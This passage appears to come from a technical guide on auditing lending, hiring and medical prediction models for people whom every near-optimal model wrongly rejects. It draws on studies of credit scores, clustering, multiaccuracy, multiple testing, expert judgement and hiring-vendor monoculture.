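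To test real features, an auditor can start by measuring how well a model ranks people within each group. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who repaid has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) did this for US mortgage applicants. They linked credit reports from 2009 to 2017 with property records and a marketing database, and used the database to infer whether each person belonged to an ethnic or racial minority. They defined "low income" as the bottom quarter of estimated incomes. They examined VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score.

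Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. Over 90 percent of rejected applicants had some credit product on file, so this measure can fill in most of the missing outcomes, but only roughly. Among approved applicants who fell behind on their mortgages, only 35 percent also fell that far behind on one of these other debts.

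| Applicants | AUC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Non-minority | 0.863 | 0.790 |
| Minority | 0.805 | 0.652 |
| Higher income | 0.868 | 0.951 |
| Low income | 0.787 | 0.803 |

Measured by AUC, the score was 7 percent less informative for minority applicants and 9 percent less informative for low-income applicants. Measured by R², which here is how closely the odds of default follow the score, it was 18 and 16 percent less informative, respectively.

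### Is the fault in the model or in the file?

A gap like this could come from the model. The signs of a reliable borrower may differ between groups, with a single model learning the majority's version, or the training data may include too few minority borrowers to influence the model much. Better modelling would solve either problem, but it can't help if the borrowers' files contain too little information to identify the reliable ones.

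Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 mortgage applicants. Their most accurate method was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The XGBoost model used 219 variables from the credit reports. They then trained a separate model for each group, and also tried a shared model that gave both groups equal weight. The commercial score was somewhat less accurate in this smaller sample than in the full data.

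| Model | AUC, non-minority | AUC, minority | Minority gap | Low-income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial score only | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 | 0.086 |
| XGBoost, shared | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| XGBoost, separate | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| XGBoost, equal weight | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

Neither separate models nor equal weights changed the gap much. The separate models used similar variables in similar ways, which suggests that the signs of a reliable borrower don't differ greatly between groups. A simpler logistic regression gave the same result, so XGBoost probably wasn't already inferring group membership and adjusting for it.

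Blattner and Nelson conclude that better prediction technology can't fix the problem, and they are right about the gap between groups. But in the table, XGBoost was more accurate for minority applicants (0.840) than the commercial score was for everyone else (0.829), partly because it was trained on exactly the outcome being tested. Still, a qualified applicant cares whether the model classifies her correctly, however accurate it is for other people, so an auditor should try the strongest available model before concluding that the features are inadequate.

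The credit files account for about half of the gap. The commercial score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. A past default also makes a file less informative. The AUC was 0.82 for people who had never defaulted and 0.72 for people with a severe default. Severe defaults were also about twice as common among minority applicants.

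Blattner and Nelson sorted files into nine types by thickness, whether they included a mortgage, and the severity of any past defaults. The groups' different mixes of file types explained 46 percent of the minority gap and 53 percent of the low-income gap. This doesn't prove that giving someone more accounts would make her more predictable, since people with thick and thin files also differ in other ways.

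The other half, which is harder to explain, is concentrated among people with no past default. Among those with thin files, for example, the AUC was 0.752 for minority applicants and 0.827 for non-minority applicants. One possible explanation was that minority and low-income borrowers use payday lenders, whose records don't reach the main credit bureaus. Blattner and Nelson added payday loan records to their models, but the gap didn't change. Another possibility is that some people's incomes are more volatile, which makes their first default harder to predict. Blattner and Nelson count this as a fault of the data. Under the definitions used here, it would be chance unless a lender could have obtained information that predicted the drop in income.

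### How much of the unequal access comes from noise

AUC is an imperfect measure of how good the features are because it also depends on how much true risk varies within the group. If everyone in a group has nearly the same true risk, even a perfect measurement of that risk will not reliably rank the people who default above those who repay.

To separate the two, Blattner and Nelson modelled a lender that uses the noisy-signal formula to estimate each applicant's risk from a credit score and other information. They also needed the risk of applicants at the edge of approval, which they estimated using the Community Reinvestment Act. The act requires US banks to serve poorer neighbourhoods, and banks lend more freely just before the regulator examines them. If a bank makes ten extra loans in that period and three more borrowers default, the marginal default rate is 30 percent.

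The standard deviation of the noise in the credit score was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. For low-income applicants, the published estimates imply a ratio of only about 1.2, even though their AUC gap was larger. This is because true risk varied much less among low-income applicants, which lowers the AUC even if the score is no noisier.

They then simulated what would happen if the score were equally precise for everyone. In the table, a rejection counts as wrong if the applicant's true risk was low enough for approval, whether or not they later defaulted.

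| | Minority, now | Minority, equal precision | Low income, now | Low income, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 37.4% | 45.4% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Gap from other applicants, in points | 17.1 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 17.0 |
| Rejections that were wrong | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Approvals that were wrong | 14.1% | 5.1% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

Equal precision removes nearly half of the approval gap for minority applicants but almost none of it for low-income applicants, and a larger share of low-income rejections are wrong than before. In the low-income group, the more precise score mainly helps the lender avoid bad risks. The main result, that noise explains about half of unequal access to mortgages, therefore applies only to minority applicants. The low-income estimates are also less certain, because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to that group.

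A second simulation removed all information about applicants except their credit scores. Wrong rejections rose from 9.7 to 14.0 percent for minority applicants and from 6.2 to 12.6 percent for low-income applicants, but only from 3.2 to 3.9 percent for non-minority applicants. The other information lenders gather already prevents many wrong rejections of people whom the score describes badly.

### Adding a feature and retraining

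An auditor with a candidate feature in mind can test it directly:

1. Measure the current model's AUC separately for the people on the always-rejected list's side of the data, such as everyone with a short file.
2. Try stronger models and separate models on the same features, to see how much of the problem is poor modelling.
3. Add the new feature, retrain, and measure the AUC again on records held back from training.
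4. Apply the real threshold and count how many more qualified people the new model approves.
5. Repeat the count of people whom every near-optimal model rejects.

In the lender example, the rent records described earlier split the short-file applicants into two halves, one that repays 90 percent of the time and one that repays 50 percent. Using these records raises the AUC within the group from 0.50 to 0.74. The lender then approves 450 of the 700 qualified people but still rejects the other 250.

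The improvement is very small across all 100,000 applicants. The group makes up 1 percent of them, so the fall in its squared error lowers the overall squared error by only 0.0004. A developer who keeps only features that clearly improve overall accuracy would probably discard the rent records.

The lender gains 250 units, so it could pay up to 0.25 units per short-file applicant for the rent records, a quarter of its profit on one repaid loan. Spread over all applicants, the gain is only 0.0025 units each, so models without the records still count as near-optimal if the auditor's tolerance is 0.01. The 450 applicants still come off the always-rejected list, because approval by one near-optimal model is enough to remove them.

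Retraining requires past borrowers who have both a rent record and a known outcome. By the sample-size formula used earlier for learning curves, roughly 90 past borrowers from the better half and 30 from the other would be enough to place each half on the correct side of the threshold. A lender that has always rejected short files has no such borrowers and would have to make some trial loans first. The test also depends on the recorded outcomes being correct, because a feature can improve predictions of a biased label while worsening predictions of the true outcome.

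### Evidence from alternative credit data

Several lenders have tried something like this. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) studies Upstart, an online personal-loan platform whose model uses education and employment history as well as credit reports. Upstart supplied the data and employs Carmichael, although the paper states that the agreement protected the researchers' independence. It compares Upstart's model with a traditional credit model that the company developed with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator.

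Among Upstart's borrowers with credit scores below 700, the score had no relationship with default. Selection could easily have caused this, because a platform that approves low-score applicants only when they look strong in other ways will have low-score borrowers who do unusually well. Di Maggio and colleagues report that their results also hold among rejected applicants, which makes that explanation less likely. Upstart's own predictions did separate good borrowers from bad ones at the same credit score.

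They also ran the test described above, adding the alternative variables to the traditional model without changing its method. This produced about two thirds of the improvement in AUC, and the rest came from Upstart's more sophisticated algorithm. The later version of *Invisible Primes*, accepted by *Management Science*, reports that the platform approves 15 to 30 percent of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject. For people with thin files and a low risk of default, the gain came mainly from the alternative variables. The better algorithm mattered more for people whose credit reports were already fairly full, as one would expect if thin files contain too little for any algorithm to use.

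The loans to low-score borrowers were no less profitable than the others, so the platform doesn't seem to have grown by making bad loans. But if every lender adopted this model, applicants whom only the traditional model would accept would be turned down everywhere. They tended to be older, with longer credit histories, and were less likely to have been to college. Some of them may be bad risks that the old model missed. Others may be reliable borrowers whose education and job history don't reflect their reliability, and an auditor would need to repeat the count with the new features to find them.

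A record of paying bills comes closer than education to what a lender wants to know. Di Maggio and colleagues cite a finding by Ghosh and others that records of cashless payments help lenders screen applicants. For people with no credit history, Chioda, Gertler and colleagues found in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* that purchases through a delivery app predicted creditworthiness among customers of a large Mexican online lender. They note that such lenders still mostly serve people who have a credit history, and still rely on conventional scores.

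The number of people who might benefit is smaller than older reports suggest. The regulator's widely quoted estimate was that 25.9 million US adults had no credit record in 2010. Kambara and Luce cut this to 13.5 million, mainly because the earlier data had left out records that contained only deferred student loans, debt collections or closed accounts. By December 2020 the figure was 7.0 million. Most of the people removed from the 2010 count have a record that doesn't produce a score, and about 25 million adults were in that position in 2020. A better model of credit reports can't help the 7 million, who have no record to analyze, but it might find useful information in the records of the 25 million. A lender could check this fairly cheaply by trying a stronger model on its existing files before buying new data.

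## Finding affected people when no group is named in advance

Models can share a blind spot that doesn't follow race, sex or age. The affected people may have moved house twice in one year, or worked for an employer whose payroll records never reach the credit bureaus. An auditor won't find them by comparing the groups that the law or common sense suggests, and so has to start with the rejected people and look for what they have in common.

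### From a list of people to a pattern

1. Divide the past cases at random into two halves and put one half away.
2. In the other half, list everyone whom all the near-optimal models reject, and mark who turned out to be qualified.
3. Compare the qualified people on the list with qualified people whom at least one model accepts, to learn what leads to rejection.
4. Compare them also with the unqualified people on the list, to learn what might tell the two apart. Use any information available, including items that the models never used, such as rent records or case notes.
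5. Write each pattern down as a rule that someone else could apply, such as "credit file under two years old and no mortgage".
6. Apply the rules to the half that was put away, and keep only the patterns that hold there too.

Two figures help judge a group that a rule picks out: the share of its qualified members whom every model rejects, and the gap between the group's average score and the fraction who turned out to be qualified. Among the lender's thousand short-file applicants, every model rejects all the qualified ones, but the gap is zero because the models predict 0.70 and 70 percent repay, so a search that looks only for gaps would miss this group.

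### Grouping similar people and comparing their errors

Clustering sorts people into groups with similar records, without any list of groups to look for. Chen and colleagues use it to decide where new features are most needed. They calculate the model's error rate for each protected group a within each cluster c,

ρₐ(c) = share of wrong predictions among members of group a in cluster c

and look for clusters where these rates are far apart. If the existing features don't explain why outcomes vary within such a cluster, a new feature might.

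The simplest clusters come from splitting people on one feature. In the Adult income data, the model missed 41 percent of high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs, but only 16 percent of high-earning men in those jobs. In all other occupations the figures were much closer, at 54 percent for women and 46 percent for men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case a more detailed list of managerial jobs could help.

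They also clustered the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. A logistic regression used the words in each patient's notes from the first 48 hours to predict who would die in hospital. A topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together, then described each patient's notes as a mixture of 50 topics. If q is the share of a patient's notes that concerns a topic, the error rate for that topic is

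sum of q over patients with a wrong prediction / sum of q over all patients

calculated separately for each ethnic group. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions for three of the topics with the most uneven results. The topic names are inferred from their most typical words.

| Topic | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 21.6 | 25.4 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 30.2 |
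| Lymphoma and transplants | 34.3 | 13.6 | 34.9 | 26.0 | 30.2 |
| Arteries and aneurysms | 5.4 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 20.4 |

Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate overall but the highest of any group for lymphoma and transplants, which a comparison of whole groups would miss. The high rate may be partly due to chance, since the data include only 832 Hispanic patients, whose notes are spread over 50 topics, and the table shows topics chosen for their uneven error rates.

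For cancer patients, Chen and colleagues also varied the size of the training set and estimated that more records would not reduce the error. They recommend adding features instead, such as laboratory results and a more detailed patient history.

When no groups are named, an auditor can compare the clusters by the share of qualified people whom every model rejects, instead of by error rate. A high share is worth investigating but doesn't prove bias, because any cluster whose members seldom qualify will have a high share. If only 100 of a thousand applicants would repay, and no obtainable information could distinguish them from the rest, every good model will reject all thousand.

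Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tried clustering without naming any group. From 2012 to 2023, a Dutch agency used a scoring rule to help decide which students to investigate for wrongly claiming a grant for living away from their parents. The rule relied mainly on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. They started with 214,599 students from 2014 in a single cluster and repeatedly split the cluster in which the high-risk label varied most in two, as long as both parts were large enough. They ended with three clusters. The rule labelled 50 percent of the 35,042 students in the worst affected cluster high risk, compared with 3 and 19 percent in the other two. National statistics, which were not used in the clustering, implied that about 41 percent of the students in that cluster had a non-European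 migration background, compared with 10 and 17 percent in the others.

The clusters were bound to differ in how often the rule flagged their members, because they were formed from the same three features as the score. Their match with migration background is more informative, because that information came from outside the data. The audit also can't show which students the rule flagged wrongly, since the agency knew the true outcome for only 3,179 students whose cases it had reviewed. For 2014, Holstege and colleagues tried no minimum cluster size below 5,000, so a group the size of the lender's thousand would have been absorbed into a larger cluster.

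### Searching for scores that lean one way

A residual is the difference between a person's score and the recorded outcome. Individual residuals are mostly luck, but if the scores in some group are consistently too low, the model is underrating that group. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, search for such groups by training a second, simpler model:

1. Take cases that the risk model was not trained on, and calculate each residual.
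2. Fit a simple model, such as a shallow decision tree, that predicts the residual from people's features.
3. On fresh cases, check whether the predicted residuals match the actual ones. If they do, the simple model has found people whom the risk model misjudges. With a decision tree, each final branch is a readable description of a group.

A risk model f is multiaccurate if no test c in a chosen collection finds more than a small amount of bias α:

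average over everyone of c(x) × (f(x) − y) ≤ α

Here y is the recorded outcome. In the simplest case, c is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, or the negative of that to detect scores that are too low. The average then equals the group's share of the population times its average residual. If 850 of the thousand short-file applicants repaid and the models still scored them at 0.70, the average would be 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015. An audit with α set at 0.01 would pass the model, so α has to be small to detect errors like this in small groups.

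Multicalibration is stricter than multiaccuracy because the scores must be right on average at every score level within every group. Suppose half of a group has a score of 0.70 and repays 85 percent of the time, while the other half has a score of 0.90 and repays 75 percent of the time. The group's average score and repayment rate are both 0.80, so a multiaccuracy test of the group finds no error, even though the lender's 0.80 threshold rejects the half that repays more often. Kim and colleagues partly guard against this by also auditing the model's positive and negative predictions separately. A lender could do the same with applicants above and below its threshold.

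In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues audited a model that classified faces as male or female. On a test set balanced by sex and skin colour, it misclassified 39.8 percent of dark-skinned women and no light-skinned men. The auditing model had no data on anyone's race or sex. In the first round, the three faces it rated as most misjudged were all women, and in the second, the most misjudged were all dark-skinned women. Five rounds of corrections, based on only 855 faces, reduced the error for dark-skinned women to 12.5 percent. On another set of photographs, the corrections raised the error for men from 0.7 to 3.2 percent and lowered the error for women from 23.1 to 11.3 percent.

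This worked because the photographs contained the information the model needed. If the features are inadequate, as with the short-file applicants, the best possible model passes every audit that uses only those features. An audit can still find the problem if the auditor has other information about a sample of people. Given rent records, a decision tree would split the short-file group into 500 people whose repayment rate is 20 points higher than their score predicts and 500 whose rate is 20 points lower. The face experiment by Kim and colleagues gives some support for using other information, because the error for dark-skinned women fell most when the auditing model used a separate description of each image instead of the classifier's own internal one.

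In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin describe another approach, which they call local patching. For each new person, they find the most similar people in a validation set (data held back for checking). If more than a chosen fraction of these neighbours' residuals have the same sign, they shift the model's prediction by the average of those residuals, unless the shift would increase the squared error among the neighbours.

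With yes-or-no outcomes, the direction of a residual depends only on the outcome, since anyone who repaid had a score below 1. The first condition therefore can't show whether the scores are too low, so only the squared-error check can. That check is unreliable with few neighbours, and Haghighat and colleagues used five. Suppose the short files differ slightly in ways unrelated to repayment, so that each applicant has different neighbours. For about 17 percent of applicants, all five neighbours will have repaid by luck, and the patch will raise the prediction from 0.70 to 1.00. Patching alone reduced accuracy on all four data sets, by 0.5 to 4.2 percent compared with averaging the models, and Haghighat and colleagues suspect that five neighbours were too few. An auditor who wants to find blind spots should use at least a hundred or so neighbours and compare their repayment rate with their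 scores directly.

Clustering and residual searches both depend on trustworthy recorded outcomes, so, like learning curves, they can't detect label bias.

### When cleaning the data removes the evidence

The same paper proposes a step called outlier correction. An auditor should treat this step with great caution because the paper defines an outlier as a case with "a label that none of the good models are capable of predicting correctly", which also describes a qualified person whom every model rejects.

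The procedure averages the near-optimal models' predictions and finds recorded outcomes far from that average. It flips these outcomes in the training data, from repaid to defaulted or the reverse, and retrains the models. In the validation data, it replaces the outcome with the models' average prediction. Haghighat and colleagues flipped about 2 percent of training outcomes in their experiments.

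They have sensible reasons for this. A few wrong records can distort the models' predictions for nearby records and make the models disagree, and wrong records in the validation set can cause local patching to make wrong corrections. Their results support the second reason in particular. With outlier correction added, local patching changed accuracy by between −0.14 and +0.10 percent, so nearly all of the accuracy loss disappeared. Outlier correction on its own did not consistently reduce disagreement between models.

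Suppose the lender has a thousand past borrowers whom its models score at 0.10, and 100 of them repaid. All 100 had paid their rent on time for years, but the models have no rent data. Each repayment is 0.90 away from the prediction, so these records would be among the first to be flipped, and the 2 percent limit on 100,000 records allows 2,000 flips. All thousand borrowers are then recorded as defaults. The retrained models predict 0 for them, the count of qualified people whom every model rejects falls by 100, and a test of rent records has no repayments left to predict. Yet the original repayments were consistent with the models, since a score of 0.10 implies that about 100 people in a thousand will repay.

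The reverse can also happen. If the procedure flipped the 300 defaults among the lender's short-file applicants, the models would predict 1.00 for the whole group, and the lender would approve them all and lose 500 units.

Before changing any outcomes, an auditor should check a random sample of the records marked for flipping against an independent source, such as bank statements. If all 60 records in a sample are mistakes, probably no more than about 5 percent of the rest are correct, and flipping them is reasonable. If many of the 60 are correct, the auditor should fix only the proven mistakes and look for what the correct records have in common. Ideally, the auditor would also keep the original outcomes and repeat the count of always-rejected people on both versions.

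The paper's third technique, pairwise reconciliation, edits disagreeing models' predictions until they nearly match. Haghighat and colleagues state that it does not directly address a bias the models share, since those models don't disagree. It cut the disagreement rate by more than 99 percent on the Adult and COMPAS data, but reduced the average gap between predictions and similar people's outcomes by only 5 percent on Adult and 2 percent on COMPAS. Even those reductions don't prove that bias fell, because more extreme predictions can shrink the gap without being more accurate. In a group that repays 70 percent of the time, a correct prediction of 0.70 has an average gap of 0.42, compared with 0.30 for a prediction of 1.00.

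### How many of the patterns are luck

In a search through many groups, chance alone will make some look affected. Suppose an auditor uses half of the data to test 200 groups, five of which are truly affected, and flags a group if a gap as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. If each test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a truly affected group, the auditor can expect to flag four of the five, along with about ten of the 195 unaffected groups, so most of the flags are false.

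Requiring stronger evidence reduces false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.025 percent for 200 groups. The table shows how many groups of each kind the auditor can expect to flag.

| Procedure | Truly affected (of 5) | Falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Test 200 groups on one half, at 5% | 4.0 | 9.8 |
| Test 200 groups on one half, with Bonferroni | 0.8 | 0.05 |
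| Retest the flagged groups on the other half, at 5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Retest the flagged groups on the other half, with Bonferroni | 1.7 | 0.03 |
| Test 200 groups on all the data, with Bonferroni | 2.6 | 0.05 |

If the next step is only to pull bank statements for a few groups, the retest at 5 percent is probably the best choice because, of the procedures with few false flags, it finds the largest number of affected groups. An auditor can use the procedure in the last row only after listing all 200 groups before looking at the data. If the auditor used the data to choose the groups, testing them on the same data is misleading. Holstege and colleagues showed this by clustering artificial data in which no group was treated differently. The clusters still differed substantially on the data used to form them, but not on data held back.

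Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, recommend the same kind of split for open-ended searches. On one part of the data, the auditor fits a decision tree and treats each final branch as a group, then tests those groups on the other part. To choose which groups to flag, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, as does *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026). It ranks the m groups by p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the group were unaffected. It then finds the largest i for which

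i-th smallest p-value ≤ i × q / m

and flags the first i groups. On average, at most a share q of the flags will be false. This is less strict than Bonferroni, which limits the chance of even one false flag. If no group is affected, though, every flag is false, so the two guarantees coincide, as *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes.

Cherian and Candès applied the procedure to COMPAS with q at 10 percent, looking for combinations of race, sex and age in which the false positive rate was at least five percentage points above average. They flagged nearly every subgroup of people under 25, although much of the earlier debate had been about race. Among Black defendants, the elevated rates were concentrated in the young.

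### Asking people who know more than the records

Loan officers, caseworkers and doctors often know things that nobody entered in a database. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, provide a way to test whether this knowledge could separate cases that look the same to every model. They call a set of people α-indistinguishable if, for every model f in a chosen class,

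|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within the set

The covariance is zero when a model's predictions have no linear relationship with the outcome Y. People whom every model rejects form such a set with α = 0 if f(X) is the yes-or-no decision, because a decision that is always "no" can't vary with the outcome. An auditor can run the test as follows:

1. Take past cases that every model rejects, both qualified and unqualified, and sort them into narrow bands of similar scores. Otherwise an expert could do well just by recognising what the scores already show.
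2. Give the experts everything they would normally see, but hide the outcomes and the scores.
3. Ask them which people they think are qualified.
4. Within each band, compare how often the "yes" and "no" cases turned out to be qualified.
5. If the rates differ, ask the experts what they looked at. Their answers are candidates for new features.

Suppose a loan officer with access to rent receipts says yes to 500 of the short-file applicants, of whom 450 repay, and no to the other 500, of whom 250 repay. The covariance between the officer's judgement and repayment is 0.45 − 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.10. A theorem in the paper guarantees that, within an α-indistinguishable set,

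squared error using the expert's judgement + 4 × covariance² ≤ squared error of any model in the class + 2α

The lender's models have a squared error of 0.21 on this group. Using the officer's judgement to make the predictions reduces it to 0.17, a drop of exactly 4 × 0.10². In a sample of 40 past borrowers, 20 from each half, the gap would typically be about three standard errors.

Alur and colleagues tested how well eight leading models and three radiologists could detect a partly or fully collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the models. But all eight models gave a positive diagnosis for the same 148 patients, and the published rates imply that 42 of those patients did not have the condition. The radiologists correctly cleared 18, 20 and 8 of the 42. They also missed 17, 29 and 7 of the 106 real cases, so relying on any one of them for these patients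 would have produced 41 to 51 mistakes, compared with the models' 42. The radiologists' judgements contained information that the models' diagnoses lacked, but whether it would improve decisions depends on whether false positives or missed cases matter more.

The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so this result suggests that the models failed to use the features fully, rather than that features were missing. The comparison also favours anyone trained as a radiologist, because the majority vote of five other radiologists determined the correct answers.

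A second experiment is closer to the lender's situation. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded, while models used only 33 features extracted from each photograph. A model built so that shallow decision trees could not improve its predictions was right 72.2 percent of the time, and the best set of human guessers was right 67.3 percent of the time. Yet among photographs with similar model scores, the human guesses still helped to predict success. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) applied an earlier version of the test to emergency doctors assessing patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. According to Alur and colleagues, the algorithm was again more accurate, but the doctors had information it lacked.

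Finding no covariance is weaker evidence than finding some. If every loan officer rejects short files out of habit, they will reject all thousand applicants, and the covariance will be zero even though rent receipts would have distinguished between them. Asking people outside the organisation, such as housing advisers who deal with tenants every day, reduces that risk.

The test also needs outcomes for the people the experts would reject. A diagnosis doesn't change whether a lung has collapsed, but a lender whose officers have always followed their own judgement has repayment outcomes only for the applicants they approved. It would have to make some trial loans to people the officers doubted.

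## Checking for repeated rejection across employers and vendors

A qualified person whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply to another, and the mistake matters much less if the second employer judges them differently. The checks so far use one organisation's records, so they can't show whether other employers would reject the same person. Systemic rejection occurs when every decision-maker a person applies to turns them down.

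One reason to expect repeated rejection in hiring is that many employers use the same or similar screening algorithms, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 60 percent of the Fortune 100 companies were using screening algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue, by May 2023. Separate models can also agree because they learned from the same records. The abstract of *HAI Weekly Seminar with Kathleen Creel*, a Stanford HAI talk by a coauthor of the hiring paper, describes experiments on US census data in which sharing training data consistently made people's outcomes more alike.

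### Linking one person's applications

1. Obtain records that identify the same person at every decision-maker. A vendor that serves many employers may already hold them.
2. Submit some identical applications twice. In July 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reported that a recruitment algorithm had scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. Random scoring can hide the fact that two employers use the same criteria.
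3. Group people by how many applications they made, and calculate the share of each group rejected everywhere.
4. Compare that share with the share expected if the decisions were independent.
5. Count separately the cases in which two employers used the very same model, since a second rejection is then automatic.
6. Repeat the comparison among people known to be qualified.

For step 4, suppose three employers reject 40, 50 and 60 percent of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, all three will reject 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 12 percent of the people who apply to all of them. The number of acceptances per person follows the Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent trials with different chances of success. Here, 38 percent of people would get one acceptance, 38 percent two and 12 percent three.

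If 1,000 people applied to all three employers and 200 were rejected everywhere, that would be 80 more than expected, or nearly eight standard errors. At most 400 could be rejected everywhere, because the most lenient employer accepts the other 600. All 400 would be rejected everywhere if the three employers ranked people with the same model and differed only in their cut-offs.

In practice, people apply to different places, so the baseline has to be worked out for each person and then averaged:

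expected share rejected everywhere = average over people of the product of (1 − sⱼ)

where sⱼ is the share of applicants that position j accepts, and the product covers the positions to which the person applied.

The comparison can mislead if people stop applying once they succeed. Suppose every decision is a coin toss, and people stop after one success or two attempts. Everyone who applies twice has already been rejected once, so half of them will be rejected both times, although the baseline is 25 percent. An auditor can avoid this problem by running each person's application through all the models, regardless of which jobs they applied for.

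### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor whose models screened applicants for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The data cover 3,372,132 people, 4,197,168 applications and 1,746 positions. The vendor could not veto the findings.

Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games intended to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role from random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58.2 percent of the applicants for a position. Bommasani and colleagues count the rest as rejected because each position drew an average of 2,404 applications, too many to review by hand.

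Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses a person's results for up to 330 days. Someone who plays badly once may therefore carry those results into every pymetrics application for most of a year. Also, 42 models served more than one employer, though few people applied to two employers that shared a model.

Ten percent of people who made four applications were rejected every time, as were 4 percent of those who made ten. If every position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8 percent, only about 3 percent of people would have been rejected four times out of four, and 0.02 percent ten times out of ten. Some positions are stricter than others, which changes this baseline somewhat, but independent positions would each have to reject about 72 percent of applicants for 4 percent of people to be rejected all ten times.

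The 4 percent who were rejected everywhere are only about 21 people, because most people applied once and just 522 made exactly ten applications. However, the observed rate was above the baseline at every number of applications the study examined.

Bommasani and colleagues also compared recommendations by race. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants. The ratio of 0.90 passes the US four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason for scrutiny. But when they examined each position separately, 10.6 percent of positions had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap, and 25.9 percent of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. The corresponding figures for Asian applicants were 5.3 and 14.7 percent. Pooling positions can hide such gaps because a model that favours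 a group for one job offsets a model that disfavours it for another. The researchers' summary for Stanford HAI, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, says that the tools "increase racial bias". The study doesn't establish an increase, because it has no data on whom the same employers would have chosen without the tools.

### Running every applicant through every model

Because a pymetrics model always gives the same results for the same game data, the vendor could calculate what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. It did this for 939 randomly chosen applicants and 495 models. No one was rejected by every model, and the least successful applicant was accepted by 52.

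Even so, if that applicant applied to ten positions whose models were drawn at random from the 495, he would have about a one in three chance of being rejected by all ten. With 25 positions, the chance would be about 6 percent.

Bommasani and colleagues also simulated a more realistic search, since nobody applies for every job. Each person could apply to any model that shared at least one applicant with a model that had assessed them. This expanded the average person's options from 1.23 models to 145. People then needed 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. This is stronger evidence of correlation than the original records, because people's decisions about when to stop applying can't affect it.

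### Why the excess doesn't show that anyone was misjudged

Employers who judge people accurately will also tend to reject the same people. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and have an 80 percent chance of being accepted by each employer, while the other half are weak and have a 20 percent chance. Each employer rejects half of its applicants, and no two employers share an algorithm or any other source of error. If everyone applies to ten employers, all ten will reject 5.4 percent of applicants. The independence baseline is 0.1 percent, and the rate in the pymetrics data was 4 percent.

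The study can't rule out this explanation because it has no independent measure of how good the applicants were. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they don't know how well the models predict success in the job. There is some reason to doubt that they predict it well, because the outcome recorded in the training data is whether someone already works for the employer, and the negative examples are random players who may never have tried the job. A model could learn to recognise the sort of person the employer used to hire, which is a form of label bias if others would have done the job equally well.

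Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment to show what hiring looks like without a shared vendor. In that experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to the baseline, and the difference was not statistically significant.

| Applications | Invented applicants | Expected to be rejected everywhere | Actually rejected everywhere |
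|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

This comparison is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, Kline and colleagues designed the résumés to be equally appealing apart from the names and personal characteristics they were testing. Employers had almost no reason to prefer the same résumés, so their decisions were bound to look nearly independent. Second, the experiment rarely sent the same résumé to more than one position, so the data usually can't show whether two employers would both have rejected it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treated résumés as belonging to one applicant if they shared a name, race, sex and several other characteristics.

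The two studies also measured different things. The experiment recorded whether employers called back, which they did about a quarter of the time, and covered only entry-level jobs. A fairer comparison would follow real applicants, who differ in ability, through employers that don't share a vendor.

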